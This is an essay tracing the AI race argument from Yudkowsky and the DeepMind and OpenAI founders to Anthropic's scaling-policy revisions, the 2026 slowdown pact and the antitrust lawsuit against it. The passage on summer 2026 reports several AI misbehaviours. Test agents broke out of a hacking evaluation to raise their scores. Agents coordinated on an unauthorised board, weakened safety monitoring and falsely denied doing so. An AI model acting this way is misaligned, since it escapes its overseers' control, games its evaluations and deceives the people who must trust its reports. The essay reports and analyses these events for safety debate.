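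By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, Musk's car company. He went further, arguing that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and run it at scale. He is the only person in these exchanges who plainly asked whether OpenAI was helping the rival it feared. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding the research by selling self-driving cars.

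Brockman wrote in an email that he wanted to expand OpenAI and, if possible, keep it a nonprofit. He also wanted more work on safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He thought OpenAI should make clear that it was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish. In the same email, he wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

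The founders' reasoning at DeepMind and OpenAI compares with the six premises as follows:

| Premise | Legg | Altman | Musk | Brockman and Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | Yes, probably many groups | Yes; stopping it is almost certainly impossible | Yes, probably Google | Yes; Google, perhaps China |
| The first system largely decides the future | Probably | It seems very important, though many AIs might balance one another | Yes, if one company controls it | Yes; it could create a dictatorship |
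| A careless one would be disastrous | 5% to 50% likely to kill everyone | Probably humanity's greatest threat | Yes | Yes |
| A careful team can make its own safe | Perhaps, once it has a real design | Nobody knows how yet | Says little | Yes, roughly, within three years |
| That team can arrive first | Yes, if it backs the right people | Yes, with many of the top fifty | Hopeful in 2015, no chance by 2018 | Yes, with enough money |
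| Its joining does little harm | Fears an arms race | Says nothing | Says nothing | Yes, if it refuses to race at the end |

Hassabis relied more than any of the others on arriving first, with a large enough lead to have time. The fourth row is the weakest. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to make such a system safe, which should have been a strong reason not to start a lab to build one first. Brockman's three years have since passed several times over.

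Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he said its chance of mattering compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless it immediately raised billions a year. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Musk was wrong about OpenAI's prospects. He might also have concluded that a lab with no chance of mattering only adds a competitor, but according to OpenAI, he started another lab, xAI, in March 2023.

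### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

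No earlier version of the race argument had included a commitment to leave the race. Yudkowsky said he would welcome a careful rival's success, but he never promised to close his own project and help. Brockman's refusal to race to the finish had become OpenAI's public commitment to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. OpenAI repeated the commitment a year later when it took on investors, adding that it would merge with such a rival even if the investors got nothing.

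The promise to withdraw matters most when few labs are left. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams are equally hostile and know nothing about anyone's ability. If one of five teams withdraws, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. If one of two withdraws, it falls from 50% to zero, because a team on its own has no reason to skip precautions.

OpenAI could easily avoid keeping its promise to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned. The obvious candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, and two of OpenAI's founders had suspected DeepMind's leader of wanting a dictatorship. OpenAI would also have to estimate the rival's chances, probably without seeing its best work, at the moment when its own staff and investors had most to lose by giving up. If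 both labs thought they were close, each could wait for the other to stop. The Charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough, so the company had to keep racing until the promise applied.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to keep its incentives in order. It has never announced that a rival met the condition. The principles it issued in April 2026 no longer include the promise (Euronews, 2026). That month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and said the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. He had taken the same position when speaking to Levy in 2015.

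### Did they get it from Yudkowsky?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anybody took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a man who by then wanted AI stopped, so the superlative may not mean much. But he is well placed to know what influenced his own decision, and the account of how Hassabis met Thiel supports what he said about DeepMind.

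Legg and Altman had other ties to this circle. Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch and argued with Yudkowsky for years. Altman's blog posts recommend Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thank Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute under its new name, for reading drafts. They also thank Holden Karnofsky, who later joined OpenAI's board, and especially Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Altman's explanation of why an indifferent machine would kill people is recognisably the one this circle had been developing since 2001.

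The case for racing is much easier to invent. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project wanted to build one before Hitler did. Germany never came close, and when Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944, he left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences that Bill Joy admired. Anyone who knows this history has a model for the race argument, and also a warning that a project can continue after the rival that justified it is no longer a threat.

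Altman's use of the name "Manhattan Project" is only weak evidence that he was following the physicists' reasoning. People in technology often use it to mean a lot of money and talent. Ben Goertzel asked in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) whether his own work needed an "AGI Manhattan Project", but he was only discussing how many people to hire.

Business competition also leads to the race argument. A founder who thinks a product is inevitable will normally want to sell it before a competitor does, even without a theory of superintelligence. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in their September 2017 email that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. Some researchers had reasons to pursue AI even without a rival. The Wire describes a conversation in which Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he worked on AI if he expected people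 to misuse it. Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

The founders seem least likely to have arrived on their own at the belief that AI could kill everyone by accident, and that the first powerful system might determine whether it did. Few people in business or computer science believed this in 2010, and those who did had mostly learned it from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their friends. Without this belief, Altman would have had an ordinary reason to compete with Google but not a moral one. So the founders probably got their view of the stakes, some of their money and many of their contacts from that circle, and could have worked out for themselves that they should be first. Yudkowsky had given up his case for haste more than a decade earlier, and *Superintelligence* warned that a race would tempt developers to neglect safety. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen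 on the subject, and three months later he proposed entering the race.

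## 2021–2026: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and promises to stop

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. They extended the race argument, reasoning that a careful lab might make careless ones more careful as well as get ahead of them.

### A careful lab at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI could matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. It argued that safety researchers need to study very strong models, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and some methods of training a model to behave well work only on large models. These models are expensive, so a lab that wants to study them needs a lot of money.

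Shane Legg told Yudkowsky in 2008 that people working on safety without a real design would miss important things. Anthropic used much the same argument as a reason to start a company. But the argument only establishes that safety researchers need access to strong models, which they could also get by working at another lab. In 2021 few outsiders had such access. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators in, which weakens this part of the case for a separate company.

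The second part of Anthropic's reasoning is its effect on competitors, which Amodei (2026) called a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract good staff. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few people do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He also hoped that detailed reports on risk would help the public and governments oversee the industry. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

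Amodei denied that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In the formula for joining a race, he thinks *c′*, the rivals' chance of a good result once the team has joined, can rise above *c*, their chance without it. The invented team has a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of building safely, and its rivals' AI would go well 10% of the time. If the team's example raises the rivals' figure to 15%, the overall chance of a good result is 22%, compared with 18% if it has no effect on them. Even if the team loses, it has raised the chance of a good result from 10% to 15%.

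He acknowledged that although a leading company has more influence, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore pushes *c′* both up and down, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Anthropic still makes the older argument too. In guidance for its AI model, Claude, the company described its position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted the passage to mock it, given the company's defence work. Amodei wants to set an example among American companies, but he still wants to beat China. In the essay where he rejected the rush to be first, he gave as one reason against a pause that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

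Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found the 2023 document unpersuasive because it did not discuss anybody's incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist. Its filing to go public in October 2026 provided part of an answer. Fortune reported that a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic's stock would elect most of the board, while the seven founders would control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to hurry, though the founders still can. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but people who believe that the first system may decide the future also have a non-financial reason to want theirs to be first.

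### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their founding statement named one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They would sell nothing until they had built it, so that short-term commercial pressure could not affect their work.

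Safe Superintelligence's plan closely resembles Bostrom's 2003 advice to build superintelligence with great care, as soon as possible, and it has the same gap. The founders did not explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if a competitor was about to finish while safety was still behind. By April 2025 they had raised about $3 billion, so investors thought the plan had a chance.

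Unlike Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling products along the way. A lab without products has no customers to satisfy, but it also has little influence on how other companies behave, so its case depends on building superintelligence first. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company might change its plan, partly because he had come to see some value in showing people powerful AI.

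### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, in answer to the fear that it would cut corners under pressure. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and required stronger protections against theft and misuse for more capable models. If its models became too capable for its protections, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a passage PC Gamer later quoted.

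The policy depended on noticing the danger in time. Anthropic promised to test a model at least every three months, and whenever its effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be below that level.

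An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) log of changes lists several lapses from the first year. The company had finished one set of tests three days late. More importantly, it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and it said its methods could not confidently predict such margins. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but they meant that nobody could be sure the tests would give a warning when they should.

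The policy then changed as follows, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise to pause; doubled the longest interval between tests to six months; dropped the fixed sixfold margin; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
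| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer required its next level of security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with public goals, risk reports and commitments that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic could still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews of risk reports |
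| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research; fewer staff have to see unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic argued that the excluded insiders had little effect on the dangers it was guarding against. That may be true, but the narrower requirement in Version 2.2 took effect only eight days before the company first applied the higher security level to a model and had to meet it.

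Until then, the central promise had remained in Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic never disclosed a halt forced by that promise. The company had also reserved the right to lower its standards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without similar protections. Some outsiders nevertheless recalled employees telling them that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens.

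In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its unilateral promise to stop. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

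### When rivals don't stop

In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the original race argument, now used to explain why a careful company can't promise to stop. Anthropic gave up the promise before facing such a case, noting that "this situation has not yet arisen".

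The argument is strongest when many careless developers are close behind, and much weaker when only two labs lead. Anthropic also assumes that its rivals' speed is fixed, even though it believes it can influence them because they pay attention to what it does.

Version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that are linked to a doubling in the pace of AI progress:

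| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
| Every rival with such a model can show that it is careful | Delay until Anthropic is at least as careful |
| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
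| A close rival is careless, or nobody can tell | No specific promise |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's table, but it follows from the others and is the situation the race argument was always about. Anthropic wrote only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases it had not covered. The first row resembles Yudkowsky's controlled ascent of 2001, in which a team could pause only as long as its lead allowed.

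The policy in the second row requires a lot of evidence. Suppose four rivals are close, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that it is careful. The chance that all four can is only 41%. If every company had this policy, they might all carry on despite being willing to wait, because none could verify the others' safeguards.

The value of the promises also depends on the threshold for a highly capable model, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. If better chips and algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in effective computing power in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research dramatically but other causes are slowing it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Two months later Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing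 "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The threshold is meant to detect this kind of acceleration, though "drastically faster" does not necessarily mean twice as fast.

OpenAI had already covered the same case in the April 2025 version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Under both companies' rules, a careless competitor can be grounds for lowering safety standards, and the promise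 in OpenAI's Charter never covered such rivals.

### Can a careful lab make its own AI safe?

The best evidence on this premise comes from the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the break-in as an autonomous effort to score higher on the test.

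METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This was a real case of something like the score-chasing machine that Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2003, and it was harder to contain because many agents were helping one another.

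Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepted that the economic damage was minimal. But he thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests. In September OpenAI's agents escaped again, and Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time. Fortune also reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. On 20 October OpenAI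 described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

These cases show that two companies founded by people who feared uncontrolled AI could not reliably control their own. They don't show which lab is the most careless, because a company that looks hard for such cases and publishes what it finds will report more of them than one that doesn't. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI's goals match people's intentions), said the company did not have a plan yet. Amodei still believes that building AI safely is possible, and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

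The evidence differs on the two parts of the premise. Careful work has slowed companies less than critics of safety might have expected. OpenAI paused training in July and was still among the leaders in December, while Anthropic spent years on safety and ended up in front. Yudkowsky's guess in 2001 that caution would seldom decide a race looks reasonable so far. But he was guessing how long it would take to make an AI safe, and these companies have only spent time making it safer, so they can't know how much time the rest would take.

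### More careful rivals, or just more rivals?

Several AI companies were founded out of fear of other developers. OpenAI was started to counter DeepMind, and people who left OpenAI later started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Some of these people might have worked on AI elsewhere, so not every new lab is a net addition to the race. But unlike a dissenting employee, a company can raise billions of dollars and train its own models.

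Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the public race began without Anthropic. This is evidence that one company's restraint does not stop the others, though Anthropic was small then and few people knew it was holding back.

Anthropic did not stay behind for long, and by 2026 it was one of the companies setting the pace. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then releasing models that advanced the frontier without clearly acknowledging that the policy had changed. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that the company's own Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global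 cybersecurity landscape".

Rivals have also copied Anthropic's precautions. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar framework in May 2024. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to employees', with offices, badges and laptops. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, but kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

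The pledge is the best support for Amodei's theory. Anthropic had to exist to make it, and OpenAI might not have made it alone. But it is hard to give Anthropic all the credit, because OpenAI had just suffered the worst incident in the industry and had its own reasons to reassure people.

Companies also seem more likely to adopt one another's safety practices when those practices cost little. Frameworks and evaluators are cheap compared with training a model. Stopping is expensive, and Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. The companies have therefore made one another more open about risks, but competition has also made it harder for any of them to promise to avoid those risks.

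Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, thought competition was winning. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Hubinger replied that he was correct. In its defence, Anthropic says it has made the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Amodei wrote that it had given up revenue or large parts of its lead at many points. Coxon and Anthropic could both be right, because the company may have made its competitors somewhat more careful while helping to bring the dangerous period closer.

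### The companies ask to slow down

Anthropic had started to change its public position before Coxon resigned. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, if companies could verify that others were doing the same. Felstead (2026), a legal commentator, warned that antitrust law might prevent this. The same month, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

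In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Altman, who had paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

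Amodei went further on 12 September. His essay proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the access described above, so that others can check whether it is keeping its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

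The hardest international agreement would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so might make everyone much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The comparison is weaker if AI has the cliffs that Yudkowsky described to Hanson, because a country that secretly broke the speed limit could then gain a much larger advantage than a few extra missiles would give it.

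He had opposed calls for a pause in 2023 and still thought he had been right, because the models of that period could not deceive or act coherently enough to teach researchers much. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to save a delay for when it is most useful. But governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and work out how to inspect data centres, neither of which requires a deceptive model to study. Waiting also made a slowdown more expensive, because by 2026 the companies had much more revenue and many more investors to protect.

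Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed on the day the essay appeared, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This was unusual for people who had founded companies largely because they distrusted one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and argued that the industry should not be allowed to police itself. A common slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei himself presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His motives don't determine whether the plan would work, but they are a good reason to have somebody else enforce it.

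Companies that agree to compete less usually break the law, so Amodei wrote that the government might have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

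On 18 September four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Musk's chatbot, Grok. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They asked for triple damages and an order to end the agreement. Their lawyers, who had no leaked emails or secret witnesses, described a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The lawyers used Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

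The plaintiffs did not accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and they did not object to a company slowing down by itself, which Anthropic had said in February it could not promise to do. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a company may slow down alone and risk falling behind, or ask the government to slow everyone, but companies cannot legally agree among themselves to slow down. In models of AI races, developers usually avoid disaster through such an agreement. An agreement to let inspectors into every lab would probably be easier to defend than one on how fast to improve, because it would not directly reduce what customers get. The lawsuit could therefore discourage agreements on pace without discouraging agreements on inspections, which are less demanding but also less useful.

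Help from Washington looked unlikely that autumn. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But Amodei noted in November that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

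On 30 November, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, Anthropic slowed down alone when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision. It described a delay in training, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delayed release. The difference matters because a company that only postpones a release can still use the model to build its successor.

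Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay, which suggests that the company could have promised more in February without alarming investors. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only one day's trading and six weeks is a short delay for a company that is ahead. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

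## 2014–2026: From building first to asking for a halt

MIRI spent the decade after 2013 looking for a way to make AI safe, then lost hope of finding one in time. It worked first on the mathematics of goal-directed agents and, from 2017, on ideas that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the second effort had "largely failed". Until about 2023, by its own account, MIRI still had more hope in a technical solution than in governments. It hoped that somebody would build an AI with the right goals, and that this AI would deal with the others.

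### The pivotal act

MIRI now wanted the first AI to do less than in 2004, when Yudkowsky wanted it to work out what humanity would wish for and act on that. He now thought a team should build a limited AI that could safely carry out one very large task, which should get the world out of danger from everybody else's AI. He called such a task a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later".

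The definition is deliberately strict. Curing cancer doesn't count, because another team could still build a lethal AI the following year. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but it doesn't count either. One example that does count is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the copies have 5,000 years to work out how to make a more powerful AI safe. A cruder example, quoted on the *Pivotal act* page of Issa Rice's wiki, is to release self-copying machines that "melt all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. Yudkowsky said he didn't advocate this, and used it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be.

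The case for such a plan is that winning the race once may not be enough. If a careful team builds a safe AI but does not stop others from building their own, and there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds a lethal one, the chance that this happens within ten years is about 65%. An AI built for a single well-defined task should also be easier to make safe than one that has to look after the whole world.

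Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thought that merely planning such an act would do harm, years before anyone could carry it out. A lab that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who are comfortable with that. Competitors learn about the plan when staff change jobs, and then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety. If the lab gets a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. Critch also argued that even if somebody must stop the careless projects, it needn't be the lab. The lab could show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argued for spreading the work across many institutions, which he thought would create safer relations between labs and militaries.

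Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him on the danger. In the model, teams drop more precautions the more they dread a rival's success, and announcing that you will destroy your rivals' computers seems likely to make them dread yours. Gentler acts, such as running the fifty researchers, would alarm people less, though a rival might not believe that the winner would stop there.

Yudkowsky had a different objection to his own plan. He wrote that nobody had named a "pivotal weak act", an action that would prevent any other AI from destroying the world but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. If no such act exists, the limited AI has to be powerful enough to kill everyone, and the team already needs the theory it hoped the limited AI would give it time to develop.

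### Shut it all down

He made that argument in "AGI Ruin", a June 2022 list of more than forty reasons for pessimism. He thought a team would have to get a dangerously capable AI right on the first critical try, and that nobody had a workable plan for doing so. He also still thought people couldn't simply decide not to build it, because chips were everywhere, researchers kept publishing better methods, and about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. Since he believed nobody could make AI safe or stop it, he had very little to recommend.

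Nine months later, in March 2023, an open letter that eventually drew over 30,000 signatures asked for a six-month pause on training the largest models. Yudkowsky called this too little in *Time* magazine and asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would track every advanced chip and lower the permitted size of a training run as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In 2001 he had said that relinquishment required a "we" that did not exist, and he was now asking governments to create one by international agreement.

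Yudkowsky hadn't found an easier way to enforce a halt. He thought governments were very unlikely to agree to one, but he had heard that people outside the technology industry found the idea quite reasonable, and it seemed wrong not to ask. MIRI followed him in its January 2024 strategy update, because it had less hope than before that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Its top priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the laws and equipment they would need to stop AI later.

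MIRI admitted that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" and said it preferred them because everything else looked worse. This is grading on a curve, which Yudkowsky had sworn off in 2002. It is more defensible here because a failed treaty campaign doesn't kill anybody, though it does take up the time of people who might have done research. One staff member dissented in the update itself, arguing that in the longer run research was what MIRI was best at.

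Yudkowsky's 2001 case for a careful project over a ban depended on the project being much safer than a failed ban. If the project is as dangerous as a failed ban, a ban with any chance of success is better. He could therefore come to favor a ban without becoming much more hopeful that one would succeed.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI wrote of braking "for a very long time". The following month, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that anyone who builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods will kill everybody, whatever their intentions. They proposed a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than about eight of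 the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would ban research into more efficient methods.

The treaty resembles the rule that Bill Hibbard drafted for Yudkowsky in 2003. The limits are also fairly close, since eight of the chips in the book perform very roughly eight times as many operations per second as Hibbard's threshold. Yudkowsky was right that the goal Hibbard wanted to give such machines was dangerous, but he later called for much the same inspections.

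Yudkowsky and Soares still fully accept two of the race argument's six premises, that the first superintelligence decides the future and that a careless one is disastrous. They have dropped the claim that a careful team can make its own superintelligence safe without sacrificing too much, and without that claim there is no point in being first. They also reject the idea that one more project does little harm. They still expect someone to build AI if governments do nothing, but they no longer claim that this will happen whatever we do.

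MIRI still wanted superintelligence to be developed eventually, and wrote that never developing it would be "an enormous tragedy". Yudkowsky and Soares want people to become more intelligent first, perhaps by uploading, and then work out how to build it. In the *Plan* of 2000, Yudkowsky had thought uploading would take too long.

### Running on thin ice

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, had made a case for slowing down that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. In "Let's think about slowing down AI", posted in December 2022, she observed that people who feared a machine that would take over the world often planned to build another such machine first, and that few had seriously considered trying to keep anyone from building one.

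She argued that there are many ways to slow down short of the total global ban that people who dismiss the idea usually picture. Researchers can decline to work on the most dangerous projects, funders can withhold money, and governments can set rules. Societies already forgo valuable technologies. Almost nobody clones or genetically modifies human beings, although a country that did so might gain an advantage. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA. She also argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, because the winner of an arms race gets something worth having. If the machine is likely to kill its builder, it is sensible to stay out even if a rival goes ahead.

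In *Time* the next year, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully. One person reasons that running might break the ice, but that he runs more carefully than Bob, who might be about to run.

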